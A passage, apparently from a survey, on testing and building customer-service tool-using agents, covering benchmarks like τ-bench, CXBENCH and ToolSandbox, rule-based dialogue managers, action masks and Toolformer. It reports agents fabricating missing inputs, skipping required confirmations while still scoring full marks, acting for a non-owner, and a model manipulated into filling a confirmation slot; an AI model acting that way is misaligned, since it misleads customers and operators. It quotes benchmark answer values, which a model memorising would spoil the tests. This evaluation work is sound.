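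Many sequences of calls lead to a sent message, so matching against one reference sequence would fail good runs. Lu and colleagues instead wrote milestones, which are events that must happen, and fixed their order only where it matters. For the text message these are:

1. The phone's settings show cellular service as on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
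3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database contains a text to the right number with roughly the right content.

A program scores how closely each turn resembles each milestone, from 0 to 1, and finds the matching with the highest average that respects the order. There are also minefields, events that must not happen. If $s_{M+}$ is the milestone score and $s_{M-}$ the minefield score, the final score is

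$$s = s_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}[s_{M-} = 0],$$

so a single step onto a minefield reduces the whole run to zero.

Minefields matter most in tasks that the agent should admit it cannot do. In one scenario, the agent has a tool that computes the difference between two times but no way to get the current time. GPT-4 invented the current time, called the tool and scored zero. This is a harder test of restraint than `lawsuit_search` because the tool is relevant to the task and only one input is missing.

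### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added business rules. It has an online shop and an airline, the predecessor of the τ²-bench airline in the Denver example. A language model plays the customer from a written instruction, and the agent sees only what the customer says, the policy and the tools.

One retail task features a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The instruction adds that if only one of the two is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows a single return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do both. A good run might go like this:

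1. The agent identifies the customer by name and postcode, looks up the order and finds that the bottle cost $54.04.
2. It looks up the other versions of the bed and the chair, and works out that the exchange would save $41.64.
3. It explains that only one request is possible and gives both amounts. The customer chooses the return.
4. It states the details, waits for a yes, and calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and the customer's credit card.

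The grader then computes a reward $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct write calls would produce, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The order of the conversation isn't graded, and extra lookups don't lower the reward. But an agent that starts with the exchange fails because it uses up the one change allowed on the order.

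This grading needs tasks with exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, and revised the wording until they found no more ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks the agent rarely or never solved.

Deleting the policy from the agent's prompt lowered GPT-4o's success rate only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. Common sense is enough for most of the retail tasks that an agent can solve, so a high retail score is weak evidence that the agent follows written rules.

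With τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added a telecom company whose customers have 30 tools for operating their own phones. An agent that suspects airplane mode has to talk the customer through checking it. The grader tests the final state with assertions, for example that the phone has service. When the agent could operate the phone itself instead of guiding the customer, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, both 2025 models.

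### Succeeding every time

An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time, since both the agent's wording and the customer's vary between runs. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that the agent succeeds on the same task in all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

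$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and $k = 4$. There are 210 ways to pick four attempts, and 70 of them contain no failure. The estimate is therefore 70/210, or 0.33, compared with a single-attempt success rate of 80%.

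Raising 0.8 to the fourth power would give 0.41, but this method overestimates on average, while the formula with combinations is unbiased. The observed rate is noisy, and when it is too high by chance, taking the fourth power adds more error than when it is too low by the same amount.

Code-writing benchmarks often use pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. On the same ten attempts, pass@4 is 1 because only two failed, so any four must include a success. This measure suits programmers, who can run tests and keep the version that works, but not tasks like cancelling an airline booking, where the agent can't make several attempts and keep the best result.

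Pass^k shows an operator how failures are spread across tasks. The expected number of failed conversations depends only on the single-attempt success rate. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The first has an 80% chance on every task, so its true pass^4 is 0.41. The second always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 0.80. The second agent's operator can find the bad tasks in testing and send them to human staff. The first agent can fail any customer, including one whose identical request it handled correctly yesterday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also criticize average scores for failing to distinguish between agents like these.

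Real agents fall in between. *PolicyGuide* reports results for GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench from four attempts per task, without the paper's own guidance system. The last column below is the single-attempt success rate raised to the fourth power, which is what pass^4 would be if every task were equally hard.

| Domain | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
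| Retail | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Telecom | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The failures cluster on particular tasks, which helps an operator who wants to route those tasks elsewhere. The clustering is only partial, since the first two columns would otherwise be equal.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their overall measure of reliability combines consistency with other properties, such as whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that always fails gets full marks for consistent outcomes, so that score is meaningful only alongside a success rate.

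### Right result, wrong procedure

If the agent in the Mei Davis task skips the confirmation and issues the return immediately, the database still ends up correct, so the agent gets full marks despite breaking the shop's policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward is necessary for a correct run but does not guarantee one.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, a benchmark later renamed SOPBench, scored the procedure with code. They wrote every rule twice, once in plain language for the agent and once as a program that serves as the answer key. To book a driving test, for instance, a customer must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. A run passes only if it meets three conditions:

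- The agent never takes an action whose conditions do not hold.
- The final database matches the one that the program produces.
- The agent makes every required check before the action that depends on it.

The third condition catches lucky guesses. An agent that books the test without looking up the customer's age will be right whenever the customer is old enough, and comparing databases won't reveal the guess. Across 663 tasks in five domains, GPT-4o passed 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. Those models are now old, but the method still works and doesn't need a language model as judge. However, this kind of code can check the order of tool calls much more easily than what the agent told the customer.

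Customer service has many rules about what to say. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who reports an unauthorised payment by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, the US rule Regulation E obliges it to tell the customer so and provide the address to send it to. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice.

CXBENCH has 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. It checks whether the final records are correct and whether the agent followed the procedure. The procedure check has two parts, and the agent must pass both. Code checks the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks what the agent said against a checklist. If the agent fails a single checklist item, however minor, it fails the run.

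Seven models produced 840 runs, of which 582 (69.3%) reached the correct outcome, but only 116 (13.8%) also followed the procedure. Four fifths of the runs with correct outcomes therefore broke at least one rule. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the correct outcome but only 5.7% also followed the procedure. Requiring both criteria also changed the ranking of models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 tied on outcomes at 77.5%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash met both criteria in 13.3% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 21.7%.

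The reliability of the 13.8% figure depends largely on the judge, since 329 of the 466 runs with a correct outcome but a failed procedure failed on its verdict alone. The judge agreed with an expert on 88.3% of 120 reviewed runs. The published error rates imply that the judge passed 33 of these runs and the expert passed 27, so an overly harsh judge does not explain the low figure. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, and the reviewers were software engineers rather than lawyers. The results also depend on the choice of checks. When GPT-5.4 could submit changes itself instead of leaving that to the harness, it passed on both outcome and procedure in 0.8% of runs. This rose to 18.3% when the researchers dropped the checks specific to submission.

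Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *AgenTest*. They extracted 551 rules from the prompts and tool descriptions of the τ²-bench agents and from general knowledge of each business, then built a scenario to test each one. About 60% of the runs that broke a rule left no sign of it in the final state. In one run, a customer, Alice, asked for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent added it and charged Bob's card. The rule that only the owner may change a booking is not written in the policy or the tool descriptions, so a benchmark whose tasks come from the written policy could easily omit that test.

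### Faults in the tests themselves

The simulated customers make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people read each of a sample of conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer:

| Domain | Conversations with a customer error | Errors that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

With that simulator, even a perfect agent would solve only about 87% of the airline tasks on average. The simulated telecom customer does better because its phone tools show what is on the screen, so it has less to make up. Better prompts help as well. In ToolSandbox, GPT-4o playing the user made things up in 12.4% of conversations when its prompt gave only the user's goal. Lu and colleagues reduced this to 7.0% by adding sample dialogues and a description of what the user did and didn't know.

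Some tasks have no fair solution. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated τ²-bench into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In one type, the customer's instruction doesn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent can match the answer key only by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, and 27.8% of the six that did.

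Yano and colleagues also found an error in how the benchmark averages scores. If a model returned an empty reply or a malformed call, the scoring code treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and dropped the attempt from the average if the fault persisted. A model that often produced such faults was therefore scored mostly on its good attempts. The corrected version counts these faults as failures and discards only the attempts that the simulated customer spoiled. The table gives percentage success rates on the English tasks before and after the correction.

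| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 81.3 | 82.7 → 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 → 87.3 | 84.2 → 80.7 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 → 86.7 | 88.3 → 88.9 | 99.7 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 → 28.7 | 85.3 → 50.9 | 98.7 → 52.0 |

Before the correction, a model with 4 billion parameters had the best airline score in this table, although half of its airline attempts had ended in an empty reply. The correction changed the larger models' scores by only a few points.

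A revision called τ³-bench repairs faults in earlier versions, but even sound tasks can leave rules untested. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) used language models to estimate the share of rules in the benchmark's airline policy that come up in at least three tasks where the customer's request would break them. The share was 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 46% with GPT-5.4. These estimates differ considerably, but by either one an agent could ignore many of the rules and lose few points.

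### How much room is left

In 2024, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, solved 35.2% of the airline tasks and 61.2% of the retail tasks. The corrected scores from October 2026 leave much less room for improvement. Telecom is nearly solved, with two open-weight models scoring above 98%. In airline, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures are on the invalid tasks. Retail has the most room for improvement. On the 80 retail tasks that needed no repair, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 82.5%. Yano and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 only on the Japanese version, where it solved 90.7% of airline, 84.5% of retail and 99.4% of telecom tasks.

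Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. In the same tests, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, solved 76.6% of the English telecom tasks, twice the rate that *PolicyGuide* reports for the much stronger GPT-5.4. The prompts and simulated customers differed, which can evidently matter more than the choice of model.

These figures are also averages over single attempts, scored by outcome. Agents have far more room to improve at following procedure. The best model on CXBENCH, GLM-5.1, got both the outcome and the procedure right in 21.7% of its runs. The strongest agents may well do better, since Yu and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5 and used GPT-5.6 Sol only as the judge.

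## Rules written by hand

Before large language models, most commercial dialogue agents were rule-based. *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search* (Eberhart and McMillan, 2021) points out that hand-written policies take a long time to make. They are common, though, where the system has only a few actions to choose from.

### Filling in a form

The standard technique is slot-filling. The system keeps a form for the task, with a slot for each piece of information that the call requires. For a restaurant booking, these might be the location, cuisine, price range and party size. At each turn the system does the following:

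1. It reads the customer's message and fills every slot that the message covers.
2. If a required slot is still empty, it asks for it.
3. Once every required slot has a value, it issues the call.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the draft textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace these forms to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. VoiceXML, a standard language for voice menus, later gave developers of automated phone lines a ready-made version of the loop. Microsoft's *The Form Interpretation Algorithm* describes how the algorithm goes through a form's items repeatedly until it has processed them all.

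Slot-filling handles two of the four choices, asking and calling. A system that also has to decline needs further rules.

### The Denver cancellation in seven rules

Suppose the airline's program has slots for `booking`, `reason` and `confirmed`. It also computes a value, `allowed`, which is true if at least one of the airline's four conditions for cancelling holds. At each turn, the program goes down this list and applies the first rule whose condition holds:

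```
1. IF the bookings are not loaded         THEN call get_reservation
2. IF booking is empty                    THEN ask which booking
3. IF not allowed, but the ticket is
   insured and reason is empty            THEN ask for the reason
4. IF not allowed                         THEN decline
5. IF confirmed is empty                  THEN list the details, ask for a yes
6. IF confirmed is "no"                   THEN say that the booking stands
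7. IF confirmed is "yes"                  THEN call cancel_reservation
```

When the customer writes "cancel my Denver flight and refund me", rule 1 triggers the lookup. Only one booking goes to Denver, so the program fills `booking` with QX7R2M. The ticket is basic economy, bought three days ago, and insured, so the program follows rule 3 and asks for the reason. If the customer has flu, which the insurance covers, the program sets `allowed` to true and asks for a yes under rule 5. If the customer's plans have changed, the program declines under rule 4, however often the customer asks.

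Before launch, a reviewer can check that every path to `cancel_reservation` requires a lookup, a valid condition and a yes from the user. The program must also clear `confirmed` whenever `booking` changes, so that a yes for one booking can't be used to cancel another.

The rules also depend on a separate step that turns the customer's words into slot values. Industrial systems usually do this with a classifier that assigns each message one intent from a fixed list, such as `cancel_booking`, and picks out names, dates and places. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) lists the problems with this design. A customer who says "I lost my wallet" might want to block a card or replace one. The classifier gives a message the same intent regardless of what came before it. And once there are several hundred intents, developers can no longer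 keep track of them.

### Simulated diners and real ones

*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) presents a testbed for finding out whether a network trained only on transcripts could replace hand-written rules. It has five tasks with simulated restaurant customers and a sixth made from recorded conversations between real people and spoken restaurant-finding systems. At each turn, the system under test must pick the recorded bot's next message or call from thousands of candidates.

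The learned system was a memory network, a neural network that stores earlier turns and retrieves those most relevant to the latest message. The table shows the percentage of turns each system got right.

| Task | Hand-written rules | Memory network |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing fields, then issue the call | 100 | 99.9 |
| Update the call when the customer's wishes change | 100 | 100 |
| Offer restaurants in order of rating | 100 | 74.9 |
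| Give a phone number or address | 100 | 59.5 |
| Full simulated dialogues | 100 | 96.1 |
| Dialogues with real people | 33.3 | 41.1 |

The perfect scores show only that the simulator is predictable, as Bordes and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated customers use 43 sentence patterns, and the simulated bot always asks for missing fields in the same order. A programmer who knows this can reproduce the simulator's rules by hand.

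For the recorded conversations, Bordes and colleagues studied the training data and wrote 28 rules, triggered by features such as particular words or the position in the dialogue. The rules did badly for several reasons. Real people phrase requests in ways the rules don't cover. The recorded bots misheard their customers and sometimes responded to the wrong request. The bots also varied the order of their questions, so a rule that puts the price question first counts as wrong wherever the recorded bot asked about the area first.

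In *Hybrid Code Networks*, Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) analysed their own system's errors on the same data and found that the bots in the test set followed different policies from those in the training set. This may partly explain why the rules scored 40.7% on the dialogues that Bordes and colleagues used for tuning, but 33.3% on the test set.

So the 33.3% does not mean that two thirds of the rule-based system's replies would have been useless to a customer. The score measures how well a system predicts what an erratic bot did next, and the memory network was somewhat better at that. Neither system got a single real dialogue right from start to finish. (Bordes and colleagues also had chats from a human concierge service, where requests were so varied that they didn't attempt to write rules.)

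Sorting restaurants by rating takes one line of code, but after training on 1,000 simulated dialogues, the memory network got every turn right in only 2% of the simulated dialogues that required sorting.

### Switching off forbidden actions

Williams and colleagues divided the work. Their Hybrid Code Network learns which action to take next, and ordinary code does the sorting, keeps track of names and dates, and forbids actions that make no sense yet. In a banking system, for example, the code could rule out retrieving an account until the customer has logged in. One turn goes as follows:

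1. The customer's text arrives, and the software converts it into numbers that represent its words and general meaning. It also picks out entities, such as a city or a person's name.
2. The developer's code stores the entities. It returns an action mask, a list with a 1 for every action that is permitted now and a 0 for every action that isn't.
3. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the conversation from turn to turn, takes all of this as input and gives each action a probability.
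4. The software multiplies each probability by its entry in the mask, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. The system takes the most probable action. Developer code fills in the details, for instance by putting "Seattle" into a template that asks the customer to confirm a city.
6. If the action is a call, the software runs it and the result becomes input for the next turn. If it is a message, the customer receives it.

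If the network gives action $i$ the probability $p_i$ and its mask entry is $m_i$, the probability after step 4 is

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\, p_i}{\sum_j m_j\, p_j}.$$

Suppose the airline's agent has three actions and the customer has not yet said yes. The network's probabilities here are invented.

| Action | Network's probability | Mask | After masking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the booking | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
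| Ask for a yes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Decline | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Without the mask, the agent would have cancelled the flight. With it, the agent asks for confirmation.

The mask does not change how the permitted actions rank against each other. If the network gave the three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 and the mask blocked the first, rescaling would give 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent would turn away a customer who is entitled to a refund. The developer must also permit at least one action at every turn, because otherwise the denominator is zero.

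Masking also makes training easier. The probabilities are rescaled over the permitted actions alone, so the network's raw score for a forbidden action doesn't affect the training loss, and the network doesn't need training examples showing that the action is forbidden. But an operator can't safely remove the mask later, because the network hasn't learned to avoid those actions by itself.

After Williams and colleagues added about 250 lines of Python, the hybrid got every turn right on the full simulated dialogues with restaurant names absent from training. On the dialogues with real people, its four variants scored between 52.7% and 55.6%, well above the memory network's 41.1%. Accuracy on these dialogues was 1 to 3 points lower with the mask, perhaps because the recorded bots did things that a sensible mask forbids. Some of them told customers that no restaurant matched without consulting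 the database.

### Against a working help desk

Williams and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, also compared their network with the company's customer-support system, whose rules were written by support professionals. They took transcripts from two busy topics, forgotten passwords and inaccessible accounts, and judged whether each of the system's actions was the best one available. When two actions seemed equally good, they counted the rules' choice as correct. Even so, the rules got the whole dialogue right in only 64.9% of the password cases and 42.1% of the account cases.

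When an action was wrong, Williams and colleagues replaced it with the right one and discarded the rest of the conversation, since nobody knows what the customer would have said next. Counting correct dialogues would then favour the network, which has fewer chances to make a mistake in a shortened conversation. They therefore looked at which system made the first mistake:

$$\Delta P = \frac{\text{dialogues where the rules erred first} - \text{dialogues where the network erred first}}{\text{all test dialogues}}.$$

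After about 30 training dialogues, $\Delta P$ was positive, which means that the network had overtaken the rules.

This is good evidence that a small amount of data can beat a professional's flow chart, at least for choosing the next troubleshooting question. It is weak evidence about masks, because the network had none in this test. Any question could sensibly follow any other, so Williams and colleagues wrote no code to restrict the order. The dialogues were also short, averaging 2.2 system turns, and a wrong question does far less harm than a wrong cancellation.

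The rules were still useful for generating training data. Williams and colleagues ran them with customers who always gave the expected answers, and added the resulting dialogues to the training set. This greatly improved the network on the account topic, which had a large flow chart and only 56 real training dialogues.

### Masks on tokens

Developers can apply the same mask to a large language model, although the model chooses among tokens rather than whole actions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods that rule out any token that would break a required format, and others that restrict the output to valid tool names and parameters.

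A tool's name can span several tokens, so a mask has to account for every name a token could lead to. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks a token only if all of those names are unsafe. If `book_flight` is forbidden and `book_train` is allowed, the model may write `book_` but can't continue with `flight`. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities. Without that access, *MENTOR* checks the finished call and sends the agent feedback, which small open models don't always follow.

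### Rasa

Another approach keeps the hand-written program and uses the language model to read the customer's messages. Bocklisch and colleagues at Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, describe a system in which a developer writes each task as a flow, a list of steps with branches. The flow for transferring money collects the recipient and the amount, then checks the balance. If there isn't enough money, it goes back to ask for another amount. Otherwise it asks for confirmation and makes the transfer.

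The language model translates each message into short commands. There are seven kinds, which start or cancel a flow, set a slot, ask which of several flows the customer meant, answer from a knowledge base, make small talk, or hand over to a human. If the airline used this system, a customer who wrote "cancel my Denver flight, I've got flu" might produce:

```
StartFlow(cancel_booking)
SetSlot(destination, Denver)
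SetSlot(reason, health)
```

Fixed code then runs the flow until it needs something else from the customer. Because the model has the whole conversation as context, it can handle replies that a classifier can't. For example, when the system asks whether a customer is travelling in economy and the customer answers "sadly", the model sets the slot to true.

The code keeps the active flows on a stack. If a customer asks for an account balance in the middle of a transfer, the balance flow goes on top, runs to its end and comes off, and the transfer resumes where it stopped. The model's commands can add flows and set slots but can't alter the steps of a flow. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that a malicious user therefore can't override the business logic. That is true, but a manipulated model could still put a wrong value in a slot, including the slot that confirms a transfer, which the model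 fills in from the customer's reply.

Researchers at Rasa built a banking assistant twice, once with GPT-4 writing commands and once with a conventional intent classifier. The first passed 68 of 71 test conversations (95.8%) and the second passed 34 (47.9%). Both had hand-written business logic, so the first did better because it interpreted messages more accurately and used Rasa's ready-made routines for corrections and interruptions. The comparison is fairly weak evidence about real customers, because Rasa built both versions itself with the 71 tests as a guide, and the tests vary what customers do much more than how they phrase it.

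Rasa still sells this design. Its documentation page *LLM Command Generators* includes prompts written for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.2 prompt tells the model to copy slot values without validating them, because later code validates them. Developers can run an intent classifier alongside the model, and if their outputs conflict over a slot or a flow, Rasa uses the classifier's command.

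The model still decides which flow the customer wants, what goes in each slot, and whether a reply means yes. Code can reject a booking number that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that the customer meant a different Denver flight. By default, the customer receives templated messages. A developer can let a model rephrase them, but the model may change their meaning.

### Genie Worksheets

A flow fixes the order of the steps. With Genie Worksheets, which Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*, developed at Stanford, the programmer describes only the form, and a general program works out what to do next. A worksheet for the airline might look like this:

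| Field | Ask only if | Accepted values | Action once filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| `booking` | always | one of the customer's bookings | if the ticket is uninsured and no other condition holds, decline and close the form |
| `reason` | the ticket is insured and no other condition holds | health, weather, other | if "other", decline and close the form |
| `confirmed` | always | yes, no | if "no", close the form |

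When the form is complete, its final action is to call `cancel_reservation`. At every turn the program applies the same policy to whatever worksheets it has:

1. If the customer asked a question, it runs the query and reports the result, or asks for a detail that the query needs.
2. For each newly filled field, it asks for confirmation if the field requires it, and otherwise runs the field's action.
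3. It runs the final action of any form that is now complete.
4. It asks for the first required field that is still empty.

If a customer interrupts to ask how long a refund takes, the agent answers in step 1 and returns to the form in step 4, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee the interruption.

The language model first turns the customer's message into changes to the form, using the current form and the previous turn instead of the whole transcript. After the program decides what to do, the model puts that decision into words.

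Joshi and colleagues had 62 people book restaurants, submit university support tickets or enrol in courses, using either Genie, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, or GPT-4 Turbo calling the tools itself. Users achieved their goal in 82.8% of conversations with Genie and 21.8% with GPT-4 Turbo alone. For support tickets, which had the most conditional rules, the figures were 80% and 0%. On its own, GPT-4 Turbo often submitted forms too early or without asking for confirmation.

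The gap is too wide to be chance, even though each system had only about ten conversations per task. But the result is for a 2024 model, and today's models follow instructions much better. The worksheet also helped a smaller model of that time a great deal. On a benchmark of banking dialogues, GPT-4o-mini with a worksheet scored 82.5 out of 100 for choosing the right next action, while GPT-4 Turbo without one scored 55.1.

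Most of Genie's errors occur when the model interprets the customer's message. It made the right changes to the form 91.4% of the time overall, but only 85.8% of the time for support tickets, which involve seven worksheets. The most common error on support tickets was a wrong or missing knowledge query, and sometimes the model overwrote an existing form when it should have started a new one. The agent repeats its interpretation of a question and confirms every action with side effects, so an attentive customer can catch a mistake. The model also words the reply. It is instructed to express only what the program selected, but it can fail to follow that instruction, and the customer might read that a refund is on its way when the program has only requested a reason.

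### Who writes the rules now

Language models have also made rules easier to write. In *CoDial* (2025), a model converts a diagram of a dialogue into an executable program. In *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), a coding agent writes the code that reads conversations, and an optimisation algorithm chooses the moves from past data. The resulting controller solves 79% of the telecom tasks in τ²-bench without calling a language model.

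Fixing an agent's steps in code can also make it perform worse. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), an agent built this way did worse than the plain model in all six set-ups compared and cost more in five.

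## Learning from demonstrations and preference judgements

A model can learn when to call a tool by imitating demonstrations or from judgements of which response is better. Writing the rules by hand would instead require a programmer to know in advance when each call is right.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to use tools from only a handful of human-written examples per tool. The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Its tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. The method turns ordinary web text into demonstrations:

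1. The model reads a few examples of text with calls written into it. Then it gets a new text and proposes calls at the places where a call seems likely.
2. Software runs every proposed call.
3. A filter keeps the calls whose results make the following words easier to predict.
4. The researchers insert these calls and their results into the text, and fine-tune the model on it.

Suppose the text consists of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the model proposes a call just before $x_i$. If $z$ is some extra text placed in front, the model's loss on what follows is

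$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p_M(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1}),$$

where $p_M$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The weights $w$ add up to 1 and shrink to zero after five tokens, so only the next few words count. Let $L_i^+$ be the loss when $z$ contains the call and its result. Let $L_i^-$ be the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call if

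$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f,$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. The comparison with a resultless call is there because the wording of a question can hint at the next words even when the tool adds nothing.

One text gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, the model proposed a question-answering call for the river's length, which returned "6,853 km". The call scored 2.08, meaning that the loss was 2.08 lower with the result. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the average probability of the next few tokens (a weighted geometric average) rose by a factor of $e^{2.08}$, or about 8. The call passes a threshold of 1. In a medical text that mentions "85 patients (23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23, but that call scored −0.02, so the filter removes it. The filter also makes mistakes. An advertising slogan about a "fast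 train to success" led to a Wikipedia search that returned a passage about a 1971 pop single, and this call scored 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

This score resembles the utility that Wu and colleagues measured, but it uses the predictability of a text instead of the quality of an answer. On one set of factual statements with a missing word, the trained model completed 53.5% correctly, compared with 34.9% when the researchers turned off its tool calls. GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large, completed 39.8% correctly.

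Toolformer is weaker evidence that a model can learn *when* to call. Normally a model starts a call only if the token that opens one is its most likely next token. Schick and colleagues started a call whenever that token was among the ten most likely. On the factual statements, this raised the share of statements with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%, and accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%. Under the normal rule, the model had been somewhat selective, since it tended to skip the call on statements it could complete unaided. The looser rule gave up that selectivity but improved accuracy, which was worthwhile when calls carried no penalty. Training may also have encouraged calls, because the researchers dropped every text in which no call survived the filter.

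The method does not extend to write calls, which change data, because it runs each call to test whether the result makes the next sentence easier to predict. Running thousands of useless calculations does no harm, but an airline can't cancel bookings as a test. Later training sets mostly consist of example conversations containing structured calls and, often, made-up tool results.

### Why imitation leads to over-calling

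If nearly every training conversation that lists tools also contains a call, a model can learn to call one whenever tools are listed. Ross and colleagues found that two popular public training sets, Hermes and APIGen, had no examples in which the right tool or a necessary detail was missing. Glaive v2 was the only public set they found with such examples.

They saw the likely consequence in Llama 3.1 70B. On 1,062 requests with a missing detail, it chose a tool call over a question 1,009 times. Other models made different mistakes. When no tool could answer the question, Qwen 2.5 72B called one on 478 of 1,295 questions, but more often (599 times) it asked the user for information that would not have helped. It said that it couldn't answer in only 56 cases. A shortage of examples of restraint therefore doesn't always cause a model to call tools too often, but it does leave the model without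 practice at the right response.

Adding training examples in which no available tool fits the request is an obvious way to reduce unnecessary calls, but crude examples can overcorrect. When Ross and colleagues randomly paired lists of tools with unrelated requests, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to call tools too rarely.

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) wrote finer-grained examples, in which the model uses a tool for some steps of a problem but not others. They adapted questions so that each combined something models do well, such as simple arithmetic, with something they do badly, such as a hard computation. GPT-4o broke each question into steps and, with guidance from the source data, labelled each step as needing a tool or not. It then worked through the steps, running tools where the labels required them, and wrote a reason for each choice. The researchers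 discarded questions whose steps all had the same label. The resulting set has more than 3,000 questions, and they fine-tuned five models on its training portion. The table shows the results on mathematics.

| Model | Calls per question, before → after | Accuracy without tools | With tools, before training | With tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.60 | 17.3% | 13.3% | 22.8% |
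| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.88 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.82 | 47.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.79 | 72.3% | 76.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.94 | 70.0% | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Before training, four of the five models did worse with tools than without them. After training, these four made far fewer calls and scored higher than they had before training, with or without tools. The fifth, Mistral-Small, had been using its tools well before training, and its score fell by more than six points afterward.

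Qian and colleagues report that tool use fell by 24% on average across mathematics, questions about recent facts, and vague requests, but four of the five models used their tool more on the vague requests. The tool there was a question to the user, and each request lacked several details, so the increase was an improvement. In the four-way choice, the training taught these models to ask the user questions more often and call external tools less often.

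So imitation can teach a model when not to call a tool, if the demonstrations include such cases. But the labels are a weak point because all five models learned from the same ones, and models differ in when they need a tool.

### Preferences and rules in Sparrow

A demonstration leaves out what was wrong with the alternatives. A preference judgement includes one of them. Developers often use many such judgements to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ in conversation $x$ is

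$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

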